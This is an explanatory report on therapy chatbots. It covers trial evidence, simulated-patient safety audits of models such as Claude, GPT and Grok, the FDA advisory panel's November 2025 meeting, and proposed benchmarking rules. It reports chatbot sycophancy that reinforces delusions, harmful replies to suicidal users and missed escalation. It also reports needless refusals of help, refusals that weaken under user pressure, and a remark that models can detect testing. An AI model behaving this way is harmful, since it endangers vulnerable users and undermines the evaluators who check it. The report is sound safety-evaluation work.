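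*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the broadest analysis so far, which pooled 20 randomized trials of generative AI. The average effect on depression was small, at 0.21 standard deviations, and might be zero under a more cautious statistical method. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias. An earlier analysis of 18 chatbot trials, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), put the effect on depression at 0.26, so newer technology has not obviously improved the results. Therabot's much larger effect is probably a poor guide to what an average product can do.

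Trials also reveal little about rare harms. A trial of a few hundred people can easily miss an event that affects one user in several thousand, and many studies were not designed to detect harms. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found that only 18 percent of the studies it reviewed had a protocol for detecting risk.

### How chatbots respond to simulated patients

Because researchers cannot ethically leave suicidal people alone with an untested chatbot, they usually simulate the patient. One language model plays a person with a given condition, the chatbot being tested replies, and another model grades the replies against criteria that clinicians have reviewed. Researchers can run hundreds of conversations this way, but the distress is artificial, and the grading model can make mistakes.

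In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine models and simulated users. The users had depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, and each wanted something risky from the chatbot, such as agreement with a false belief or help with a dangerous plan. Replies were worst for psychosis and mania. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. One Claude model played the users and another graded the replies, which could have favored Claude. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest.

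These scores are close to a worst case because the simulated users were told to provoke a failure. Simulated users without a mental health condition drew far fewer worrying replies. The grading was about as reliable as a clinician's, which is a modest standard because clinicians often disagreed about the same reply.

All nine models now have successors. The others were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. Except for Grok, newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the results probably overstate the risk from most current models.

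Singapore's media and technology regulator tested public chatbots between May and July 2026. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, simulated six people at risk of suicide, from a teenager to an elderly person. Each had two versions, one with only suicidal thoughts and one with a plan. The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each and counted harmful behaviors, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless or discouraging contact with other people. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five such behaviors. The ranges reflect differences between products and between the two levels of risk.

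| Chatbots | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika (companion chatbots) | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 10–23% |

Even with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, nearly half of the conversations contained at least one harmful behavior. Liao and colleagues regard these as isolated misjudgments rather than a pattern. The distinction is fair when comparing products, but a single bad reply could matter a great deal to someone with a suicide plan. An OpenAI model graded the conversations, which may have raised GPT-5.5's score, though Claude did equally well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the summer.

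One of the Character.AI characters in the test was a "Therapist", but neither the team nor Weilnhammer and colleagues tested any product that its maker sells as therapy. A therapy chatbot with good filters might do better than its underlying model, but its maker would have to demonstrate that. Neither test simulated a user with an eating disorder, either.

### How a chatbot could cause harm

Excessive agreement, or sycophancy, is the best-supported mechanism of harm. Validation can help someone sad about a breakup, but it is dangerous for someone with mania who has stopped sleeping and wants encouragement for a reckless plan, or for someone with psychosis who believes the neighbors are spying. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that risk was highest when the chatbot's ordinary supportive behavior reinforced the simulated user's particular condition. A filter that looks only for dangerous words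 would miss this because each reply can seem kind on its own.

**Missed escalation** means failing to direct a person in danger to human help. *DistressBench* (2026) tests for it with 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counselors. The models tested omitted a step they should have taken to connect the user with help in 35 percent of the conversations where they recognized the risk, and the best model did so in 16 percent. Most of these failures were partial, since the model still offered some route to help.

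Too much caution can also leave people without help. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarizes a 2025 RAND comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The chatbots were mostly consistent on questions of very high or very low risk, but less consistent on those in between. ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, but both ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions that called for more care.

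**Safeguards may plausibly weaken in long conversations** because a language model bases each reply on everything said so far. After an hour of hopeless messages and sympathetic answers, the model may be most likely to produce more of the same. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, worrying behavior increased with each turn, but part of the increase may come from the study's design, because a conversation ended once the simulated user had obtained a clear failure. Scores on *DistressBench* were also lower for longer exchanges (68.5 percent) than for single messages (74.2 percent), but its clinicians did not agree well enough on individual turns for their ratings to explain the difference.

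A user's persistence may matter as much as the length of the conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers and found that the failure rate on mental health diagnosis rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager argued with the chatbot's refusal.

**Dependence** is harder to measure, because heavy use can be a sign of benefit. In the Kai trial, very lonely students used the app about twice as much as students who were not lonely, and improved more. Shoshani and colleagues still warn that relying on AI could discourage people from building human relationships, and a 12-week trial is too short to show whether it does. How a chatbot responds when a user refuses help also seems to matter. When simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* declined an offer of outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points. With an added instruction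 written for teenage users, it rose by only 1.6 points. This suggests that developers can prevent some of the harm just by adding an instruction.

**Delay in seeking care** has the least evidence behind it. A user who feels a little better after each conversation might put off seeing a doctor for months. The Rosie trial, one of the few to have measured anything similar, found no significant difference in postpartum checkups or emergency visits. But its participants were mostly well, so the result may not apply to people with untreated depression.

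### Company data and case reports

Company data can show how many chatbot users are in distress, which trials cannot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people a week, out of more than 800 million users. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if ChatGPT responded badly to only a small share of these users, thousands of people could be affected. OpenAI chose the definitions and did the counting itself, and the figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since any service that large will have many suicidal users.

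Studies of everyday use have a related weakness, which is the lack of a comparison group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms for up to a year as they used a chatbot trained on mental health data. The follow-up was unusually long, but because everyone used the chatbot, nobody can tell how many would have recovered without it.

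The evidence for the most serious alleged harms, including suicides and episodes of psychosis, comes mainly from individual cases. Liao and colleagues cite a BBC report that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old boy in Florida to kill himself, and families have brought lawsuits over several deaths. A chat log can prove that a chatbot sent a dangerous message, but it cannot show how common such messages are or what would have happened without them. The best-known cases also involve companion and general-purpose chatbots rather than therapy chatbots.

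Simulations also cannot establish how often chatbots harm real users. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a study in which 34.4 percent of conversations with popular character chatbots worsened the mental state of simulated users. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review of 119 papers listed 22 types of harm from language model chatbots and concluded that it is still unclear how often several suspected causes, including sycophancy, occur.

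### The argument from access

The strongest argument for therapy chatbots is that many people have no therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23 percent of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and that waits for mental health services average more than three months. Some people can't afford care, and others want to handle their problems alone. Offering a chatbot to one more person costs little, and it is available at night.

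Some people may also tell a chatbot things they would not tell a therapist. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of judgment and more willing to express sadness. Users often like the products, and participants in the Therabot trial rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7.

Comparing a therapy chatbot with a waiting list makes more sense for people who have no other option. For them, hope and daily attention are part of what the chatbot provides, and it hardly matters whether the improvement comes from the therapeutic technique. But people could often use a workbook or ChatGPT instead, and the Limbic Care and ChatMind trials found no clear advantage for therapy chatbots over either.

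The argument is also weaker for people who are seriously ill. They may need care most, but the Kai trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders and the Limbic Care trial excluded people at risk of self-harm. Therabot's developers did treat people with diagnosed disorders, but they kept staff ready to intervene. The evidence therefore supports offering chatbots to adults with mild or moderate symptoms who would otherwise go without help, but it does not yet support leaving a person in crisis alone with one.

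## What did the FDA's advisers say about AI therapy in November 2025?

The FDA's advisers were open to clinicians prescribing a therapy chatbot to adults with depression and then following up with them. They were much more wary of selling the same chatbot without a prescription, letting it diagnose people, and giving it to children.

The Digital Health Advisory Committee gave this advice at its second meeting, held online on 6 November 2025. The panel's eleven members included three psychiatrists, a psychologist, a computer scientist and a consumer representative. They discussed the FDA's questions without voting, and their advice does not bind the agency. Ami Bhatt, the cardiologist who chaired the meeting, said at the start that it concerned medical devices and not "broadly available generative AI platforms". Chatbots such as ChatGPT were therefore outside its scope, though speakers kept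 bringing them up.

The fullest record is the FDA's official transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The FDA also issued a summary within a day, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), and later the minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). These shorter accounts sometimes soften what members said.

### The FDA's imaginary chatbot

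In its questions to the panel, the FDA (2025) described an imaginary product and then changed it step by step. The product is a chatbot that runs on a large language model and imitates a conversation with a therapist. A clinician prescribes it to a patient who has been diagnosed with major depressive disorder and is sometimes tearful because of stress. The patient has repeatedly refused therapy but will try software, and uses the chatbot alone at home. The chatbot is meant only for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

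| Version | Users | Clinician's role | Risk, according to the FDA's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Adults with diagnosed depression | Diagnoses and prescribes | Substantial |
| Over the counter | People with diagnosed depression | Diagnoses only | Significantly higher |
| Over the counter, diagnoses and treats depression | People with symptoms but no diagnosis | None | Substantially greater again |
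| Over the counter, diagnoses and treats several conditions | People who feel sad and may have no disorder | None | Highest of all |
| Prescription, for ages 21 and under | Children and adolescents | Diagnoses and prescribes | Substantially greater than for adults |

### A prescription chatbot for adults

Members agreed that the main benefit would be earlier and wider access to care. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, added that a chatbot could free up appointments for sicker patients and offer support at 1 a.m., when crisis lines may be slow to answer. Philip Rutherford, of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing, argued that in this case "something is better than nothing with appropriate controls".

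The psychiatrists were more guarded. Omer Liran agreed with Rutherford only if the benefits outweighed the risks, and Wayne Goodman found the benefits hard to assess without trial results. John Torous said nobody knew whether the chatbot would relieve symptoms better than an ordinary one. He wanted the FDA to assume the worst case, in which wrong information leads to a death, and require proof that each chatbot avoids this.

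The panel listed risks including invented facts, bias, loss of privacy and missed signs of danger. Liran worried that a chatbot might miss an indirect reference to suicide. Jackson pointed out that software built to detect suicidal thoughts could overlook other kinds of self-injury. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, was most concerned about scale, since by his estimate about 20 million Americans have major depression. He noted that doctors report the side effects of drugs, but nobody is responsible for reporting those of a chatbot that people use alone. He also feared that companies would design the product to hold users' attention and show them advertisements.

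Several advisers suggested safeguards. Goodman would check for thyroid problems and substance use before prescribing AI therapy. He also wanted regular reports on the patient, as he would expect from a therapist he had referred someone to. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, suggested that the patient and clinician agree in advance on what to do if the patient needs help from a person. Jackson asked for a button that connects the patient to a person in one tap, through a service the developer provides rather than a state-funded helpline. The FDA's summary includes the button but gives emergency services as its example, omitting Jackson's point that the developer should provide the help.

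Dorsey said that a waiting list "is not an adequate control" in a trial because it would overstate the benefit. He proposed giving one group a simple wellness app and the other the same app with a chatbot added, so that participants might not know which they had. Torous wanted several comparisons, including a chatbot that talks about the weather. The next-day summary says only that waiting lists "may not be ideal". The later Limbic Care and ChatMind trials support Dorsey's stronger claim, since they found no clear advantage over a workbook or ChatGPT.

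Members also wanted trials to measure more than scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. Torous suggested measuring daily functioning, and Liran suggested tracking isolation, loss of friends and "AI psychosis", a term for episodes in which a chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions. Jackson asked for few exclusion criteria, so that trials include the people with several disorders or severe symptoms who would later use the product.

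She also asked for a false negative rate, but the error she described was a false positive, in which the software reports a danger that isn't there. The FDA's minutes mention only false negatives. A trial should report both error rates, because missed dangers leave patients unprotected and clinicians may stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. Joyce Ho, the computer scientist, supported tests with simulated patients to supplement clinical trials, and warned that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

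Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, came to worry that the panel was asking for so much that no product would get through review. He suggested that makers collect data on some of the more elaborate outcomes after the product goes on sale, perhaps in 10 percent of cases each year. Jackson shared his concern for companies with few resources. The panel never ranked its requests, so the FDA has little guidance on which ones a maker could postpone.

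Liran recalled that OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. A therapy product that always used the latest version could have exposed patients to that fault. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, wanted makers to track how much people use the chatbot, because too little or too much use might be bad for them. Dorsey suggested letting patients report harm to both clinicians and the FDA from inside the app. Guerrieri had also asked how specific a change control plan could be for generative AI, but the panel did not address that question.

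On labeling, members wanted users to know that they are talking to an AI, what it is for, what happens to their data and how overuse might affect them. Clarkson also asked about cost, including whether pressing the button to reach a human would trigger a $20 charge.

### The same chatbot without a prescription

The panel became much more cautious when the FDA asked about chatbots available without a prescription. Liran was "very uncomfortable" with the idea, partly because if a chatbot detected possible self-harm, the patient would be left to seek help. Goodman would consider over-the-counter sale only for mild depression, defined as a score below 10 on the PHQ-9 questionnaire, and he doubted that a self-reported score could guarantee that a patient's depression was mild.

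David McMullen, who runs the FDA office that reviews these devices, then asked what evidence would change the members' minds. Dorsey wanted proof that the chatbot works under a clinician's guidance, followed by years of safety data from thousands of people. Rariy wanted the product to confirm that the buyer has a diagnosis. Clarkson said a relative could use the same phone, so the maker should show that the chatbot does not harm people without depression. In her summary, Bhatt added that the unsupervised version should perform at least as well as one with a human involved.

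Torous warned against token human involvement, in which one clinician watches a dashboard covering 5 million patients. A rule that requires "a human in the loop" would need to specify that person's training and workload.

Jackson asked the FDA to define therapy. She suggested that if the maker dropped that word, it might be able to sell something similar over the counter as a wellness app. Her point was about unclear definitions, but it also exposes a weakness in the panel's approach, because demanding more evidence for a treatment gives companies more reason to call their chatbots something else.

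### Diagnosis without a clinician

Members disagreed most clearly about letting the chatbot make the diagnosis. Ho said that a randomized trial showing it could diagnose as well as a human would probably be enough for her. She and Rariy pointed to Kintsugi, a company that screens for depression by analyzing people's voices, and Rariy said its results agreed strongly with clinicians' diagnoses.

The company's testimony was more modest, according to the FDA's transcript. Grace Chang, its chief executive, described a study comparing the software with clinicians' interviews, but she gave no figure for how well the two agreed. She called the interviews an unreliable standard, with an agreement score of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Her product alerts a clinician during a visit rather than replacing one.

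Liran and Goodman replied that diagnosing depression means ruling out many other conditions, and Goodman knew of no biological marker for it. Goodman thought software could ask a long list of questions about things such as weight changes and thyroid tests. He would start with people with less severe symptoms and exclude anyone with suicidal thoughts, which seems to conflict with Jackson's request for few exclusions. Liran was judging the AI of 2025 when describing autonomous diagnosis as "a long way away", and models have improved considerably since. But part of the objection remains, because a chatbot cannot examine a patient or take blood.

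Jackson thought the panel should set a standard for products 10 to 15 years away. She suggested controlled sale, as with the decongestant pseudoephedrine, for which US pharmacists check identification and track purchases. Clarkson raised the risk that wealthier patients would see people while poorer ones got bots.

The panel considered a chatbot for several conditions even riskier, since each added condition is another it could miss or confuse. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, had argued earlier in the day that regulation should allow for patients with more than one disorder. He warned against tying approvals to a single diagnosis and against making every product prescription-only. He has a financial interest in the question, but he is right that depression and anxiety often occur together. The FDA made this harder to discuss by adding several conditions to its hypothetical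 only after removing the clinician. It never asked about a prescription chatbot for a patient whose doctor has diagnosed both depression and anxiety.

### Children and adolescents

The panel had the least advice about patients aged 21 and under, and Bhatt described the panel as "a little bit speechless". Rariy wanted a very high standard because there was no evidence specific to children. Dorsey asked for longer-term safety data, since two years of use could affect a 14-year-old's development far more than a 40-year-old's life. Maddox objected to adolescents using the chatbot on their own, even with a prescription.

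Liran was less worried if a clinician prescribed and monitored the chatbot. He proposed a daily dose, such as 20 minutes, after which it would lock, and he wanted an adult to be able to see the conversations or summaries. Jackson pointed out that some young people cannot get therapy because the law requires a parent's consent and the parent refuses. These concerns conflict because a teenager who is avoiding a parent may not confide in a chatbot that adults can read. Clarkson wondered whether parental involvement would help or hinder, and the panel did not settle the question.

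McMullen asked whether there was an age at which members would be comfortable treating young people like adults, but nobody named one. The members agreed that child psychiatrists should help design and test such products and that large pediatric trials were essential.

### What outside speakers wanted

The two main professional associations both asked for more oversight but emphasized different things. Vaile Wright, of the American Psychological Association, wanted regulators to close the gap between what makers say a product is for and how people use it. She recommended stronger evidence and monitoring for all digital mental health tools, including consumer apps, and possibly a joint approach by several agencies. She also proposed a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those it has chosen not to actively regulate.

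The American Psychiatric Association was more skeptical of the treatment itself. According to the FDA's minutes, its representative, Brooke Trainum, told the panel that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. She called for human oversight, standard labels, controlled research and restricted access for high-risk uses. Her judgment was strict given the Therabot trial, but defensible because of that trial's limits.

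Several developers argued that regulation was already too slow. Chang said that Kintsugi had spent about seven years taking its product from prototype to live use, with FDA review cycles of 100 days or more. Derrick Hull, of Slingshot, asked the panel to tell the FDA that generative wellness products such as Ash can be low risk if they carry clear labels and direct users to help in a crisis. He cited the agency's relaxed rules for mental health apps during the COVID-19 emergency, which he said had led to no major adverse events. This is weak evidence that Ash is low risk, because most of that period came before generative chatbots were widely available, and a lack of reports may only mean that nobody was collecting them.

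Some developers wanted lighter rules, but Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI sells a mental health app, said that a licensed clinician should take responsibility for any AI that provides care. Two MIT researchers, Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel, wanted companies to let independent testers try their chatbots with simulated patients.

Patient and consumer advocates generally pushed for broader regulation. Sneha Dave, whose organization represents young adults with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as medical devices. She suggested that changing a user's emotions might count as affecting a function of the body, which would bring these products within the legal definition of a device. Michael Abrams, of Public Citizen, wanted therapy chatbots to start in the highest-risk class. He also warned that a company could use FDA authorization to defend itself against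 people its product had harmed. None of the 16 presentations in the public hearing described the speaker's own treatment by a therapy chatbot, so the panel heard little about what users value or would give up.

### What the FDA has done with the advice

By early December 2026, the FDA had not turned any of the panel's recommendations into a requirement for therapy chatbots. The panel had asked for a clearer line between wellness and therapy, but the FDA's January revision of its wellness guidance did little to draw one. The August discussion paper addresses several of the panel's subjects, including risk levels and monitoring, but the FDA has not yet published draft guidance on generative AI devices.

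The FDA has moved faster on real-world testing, through the TEMPO pilot, which includes Limbic's voice agent. The panel also wanted more data from everyday use, but mainly to check products that had already passed clinical trials.

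## What would a therapy chatbot have to prove before it is sold?

No rule sets out what a generative therapy chatbot must prove. A company that applied today would probably need a clinical trial showing that its chatbot relieves a named disorder, along with software tests and a convincing account of how the chatbot handles a crisis. The closest binding requirements were written for older apps that deliver scripted therapy. In August 2026 the FDA described a more elaborate set of tests for generative products, but only to collect comments.

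### The requirements for older therapy apps

A regulation on computerized behavioral therapy devices, 21 CFR 882.5801, covers most older apps that treat psychiatric disorders and puts them in Class II. It dates from the FDA's 2017 authorization of reSET, an app for people with substance use disorders. It applies only to prescription products that deliver therapy for a specific condition alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment.

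The special controls require clinical data. The maker must describe a validated model of behavioral therapy for the disorder and then validate that model as the device delivers it. The maker must also document the software in detail, analyze its hazards and show that the software carries out the therapy correctly. The labels must warn that the product is not a standalone therapy or a substitute for medication.

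The regulation does not specify how large the trial must be, what the product must be compared with or how much improvement is enough. Companies work that out with their reviewers. One recent example is Motivista, a schizophrenia app cleared in July 2026, which Boehringer Ingelheim and Click Therapeutics developed under the name CT-155. Its main trial, CONVOKE, compared it with a control app, which is a harder test than a waiting list. The trial ran for 16 weeks in adults who were also taking antipsychotic medication.

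### Why a chatbot would probably need the De Novo route

A chatbot built on a language model would have trouble following Motivista through the 510(k) route. A product taking that route must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Replies that no clinician has read in advance seem to raise such questions, including whether the chatbot will invent facts or encourage a delusion. The intended use may differ too. The imaginary chatbot that the FDA asked its advisers to consider treats people who are not in therapy, but the regulation covers only products that supplement a clinician's treatment.

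By default, the law puts a new device with no predicate in the highest-risk class. Its maker can file a De Novo request for the FDA to move it to a lower class. The maker has to show that general and special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If it can't, the remaining route is premarket approval.

The first applicant would therefore bear much of the cost of working out what the FDA wants, and its competitors would benefit. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are waiting for the agency to be clearer and, in the meantime, staying with uses that do not trigger device rules.

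A breakthrough designation gives a company earlier advice from the FDA and priority in the review queue, but it does not lower the standard the device must meet. The FDA can grant one to a device that may treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options, if the device also meets another criterion, such as having no approved alternative. A company can apply before its main trial is finished, so the designation reflects a reasonable expectation of benefit rather than proof. MedTech Dive reports that a handful of generative AI tools have the designation, including two that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. None had been authorized when the article appeared.

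### What the UpDoc clearance shows

UpDoc's diabetes app is the closest thing to a precedent for a device that talks. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281), according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA authorization. Innolitics describes the cleared product as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface, not an autonomous AI physician.

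When the government told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized no generative AI device, it was probably counting only devices in which generative AI produces the medical output. UpDoc's app would not count under that definition, because it is an insulin-dosing program that uses a language model as its interface. The article's broader claim, that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way", is probably wrong, since UpDoc's app contains a language model and the FDA reviewed and cleared the app as a whole.

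The distinction could shape how companies design therapy chatbots. A developer might write every exercise in advance, let fixed rules choose among them, and use the language model only to interpret what the patient says and rephrase the text. That product would have a better case for 510(k) clearance than one that generates its own exercises, particularly if a clinician prescribed it alongside ordinary treatment. It would also lose some of the flexibility that makes newer chatbots appealing, and it could still hurt a suicidal patient if the model rephrased a sound exercise badly.

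### The FDA's risk grid

The discussion paper of August 2026 starts from the principle, quoted by Innolitics, that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The FDA would judge each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing the user to do anything, such as a risk score for heart disease.
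- It directs an action, such as going to an emergency department.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other scale measures how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A product's risk depends on both scales. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk. Similarly, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

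Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA thinks informing and directing may lie on a continuum, and that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on. The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. Innolitics reports that the FDA would look at how conversations realistically develop.

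A therapy chatbot's replies would fall in different parts of this grid within a single conversation. Explaining what a panic attack is would count as information with limited consequences. Telling a depressed user to take a walk each morning directs an action, but would do little harm if the advice were wrong. If the user then mentions a stockpile of pills, the next reply could have fatal consequences. The worst plausible exchange would probably determine how much evidence the FDA wants from the maker.

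The activity scale doesn't fit therapy well, though. The FDA's examples involve separate decisions, such as a dose or a prescription, whereas in therapy the conversation is the treatment. If a chatbot spends six weeks working on a patient's beliefs, one reviewer might decide that it is directing actions and another that it is providing fully autonomous care.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about the whole grid in its comment of 19 October. It supports the two scales but argues that they give companies and reviewers no consistent way to place a device. It wants objective criteria, with worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also fears that small differences in how a company describes a device could lead to very different burdens, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. Mental health apps already give some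 reason for this concern, because avoiding the word "depression" can keep a product out of the device rules.

The Chamber objects to presuming that patient-facing functions are riskier. It argues that the FDA should look at how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output and how urgent the situation is. That test is reasonable, but the objection matters less for a therapy chatbot. When a depressed person uses one alone at night, no one checks the reply first, and the situation may be urgent. The FDA and the Chamber would probably both put such a chatbot near the top of the consequences scale.

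The paper does not specify what a product at a given position on the grid would require. Covington points out that the FDA has not matched regions of the grid to levels of evidence or to device Classes I to III. The Chamber wants the grid kept separate from classification, which it says existing law already governs. In a press release, the American Medical Association also calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. It is easy to agree that oversight should be based on risk when the FDA has yet to say what each level of risk would require of a company. The FDA has not published a reply to the comments.

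### Ten things to test before patients are involved

A generative device has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based assessment, which borrows from the way medicine evaluates doctors. Medical students pass exams, practice under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but they aren't tested on every patient they might meet. The maker of a device would first run it through a large set of standard tests without patients, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results in clinical or realistic conditions.

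Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover. The FDA would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The last column below illustrates each element for a therapy chatbot for adults with depression, using examples that do not come from the FDA.

| Element | What the FDA would examine | Possible test for a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Time to escalation; false reassurance; too little or too much escalation | A user moves from hopelessness to a suicide plan over 15 messages |
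| Staying in scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, gradual drift, needless refusals | A user asks it to play a romantic partner |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | A user asks whether they have bipolar disorder |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, special populations | A user with depression has recently given birth |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions; conclusions reached too early | A tired user has not mentioned heavy drinking |
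| Handling numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | A user completes a depression questionnaire |
| Communication | Reading level, empathy, coercive language, excessive trust in the AI | A user wants agreement with a false belief |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations | The same warning sign appears early and late |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | A user describes despair in a second language |
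| Acting with tools | Planning, tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The chatbot can message a clinician |

The test applies to the finished product, not to the foundation model. The law firm WSGR explains that the maker's instructions, filters and interface can change how a device performs. A good score for GPT or Claude would therefore be weak evidence about a therapy chatbot built on it.

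Innolitics's list of the ten elements does not mention sycophancy or emotional dependence. A maker could test for sycophancy under false reassurance or communication, but a chatbot that is warm, clear and far too agreeable might still pass both. Of the ways a chatbot can cause harm, excessive agreement has the strongest evidence, so it probably deserves its own element. Dependence is harder to benchmark because it develops over weeks.

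Staying in scope is also harder for therapy than for most medical tasks. A chatbot authorized for depression should not adjust a patient's medication, and it should keep refusing when the patient argues, which was a weak point in the *SAFE-Teen* tests. But depressed people also talk about drinking, eating, money and their marriages. The FDA would count needless refusals as failures, so a chatbot could not simply end the conversation whenever a user left the approved topic. A company would have to make the clinical and technical judgment of which digressions are part of treating depression in advance.

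A chatbot that keeps a record of earlier sessions might behave differently after months of use, and a short test would not reveal the change. The Singapore regulator's crisis test used conversations of 20 turns, whereas Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages over the trial. Longer simulations are feasible because software can play the patient, but they need graders who can follow a slow change in tone across hundreds of messages.

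### Who writes and grades the exam

The FDA is considering rules to stop companies from grading their own products. According to Innolitics, makers would set their test methods and passing scores in advance, and the graders would be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the foundation model. A language model could do the grading if it met the same expectation of independence, so a company whose chatbot runs on Claude presumably could not use Claude as its grader.

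Public tests have weaknesses too. A foundation model may have seen the questions during training, most products may eventually score nearly full marks, and the questions may not resemble what real patients write. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether qualified outside organizations could keep secret test sets, run parts of the assessment or supply expert graders. For crisis conversations, using outside organizations seems better than letting each company write its own scripts. A secret set shared by all applicants would also let reviewers compare chatbots.

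The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it could imply that a device has general, humanlike ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs more help, with a clear account of where the system is unreliable. It also wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests. This proposal is closer to the FDA's plan than it sounds, since the plan's ten elements include those same tasks and the FDA would choose among them based on intended use. But the Chamber's concern about the word is sensible, because patients might well think that a chatbot that has passed a "competency assessment" is as good as a licensed therapist.

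*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it. This is compatible with independent grading if the maker pays for the tests and is responsible for the results, but someone else scores them.

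Some specialists doubt that the approach is new. Lenz, who advises device companies, writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation, which device makers already do. She thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier step of explaining how a company should specify what a generative device is supposed to do. Passing scores normally come from that specification. The gap is serious for a therapy chatbot because testers cannot score "responds appropriately to suicidal thoughts" until clinicians agree on what an appropriate response is, and in several of the studies described earlier they often disagreed.

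The disagreement over whether the FDA needs new methods goes back at least to the agency's first advisory meeting on generative AI. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the agency's existing capabilities sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the FDA's pathways needed updating.

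### How much a clean crisis test proves

If a company tests its chatbot on 300 independent scripted conversations, each with a user in crisis, and the chatbot responds properly every time, its miss rate could still be above zero because a rare failure may not have come up. If the chatbot misses a fraction *p* of crises, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three, in which the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures is about 3 divided by *n*.

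A perfect score on 300 test conversations is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1 percent, or 100 misses in 10,000 real crises. One miss in the test would raise that upper limit to about 1.6 percent, or 160 misses. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the company would need about 3,000 conversations without a miss.

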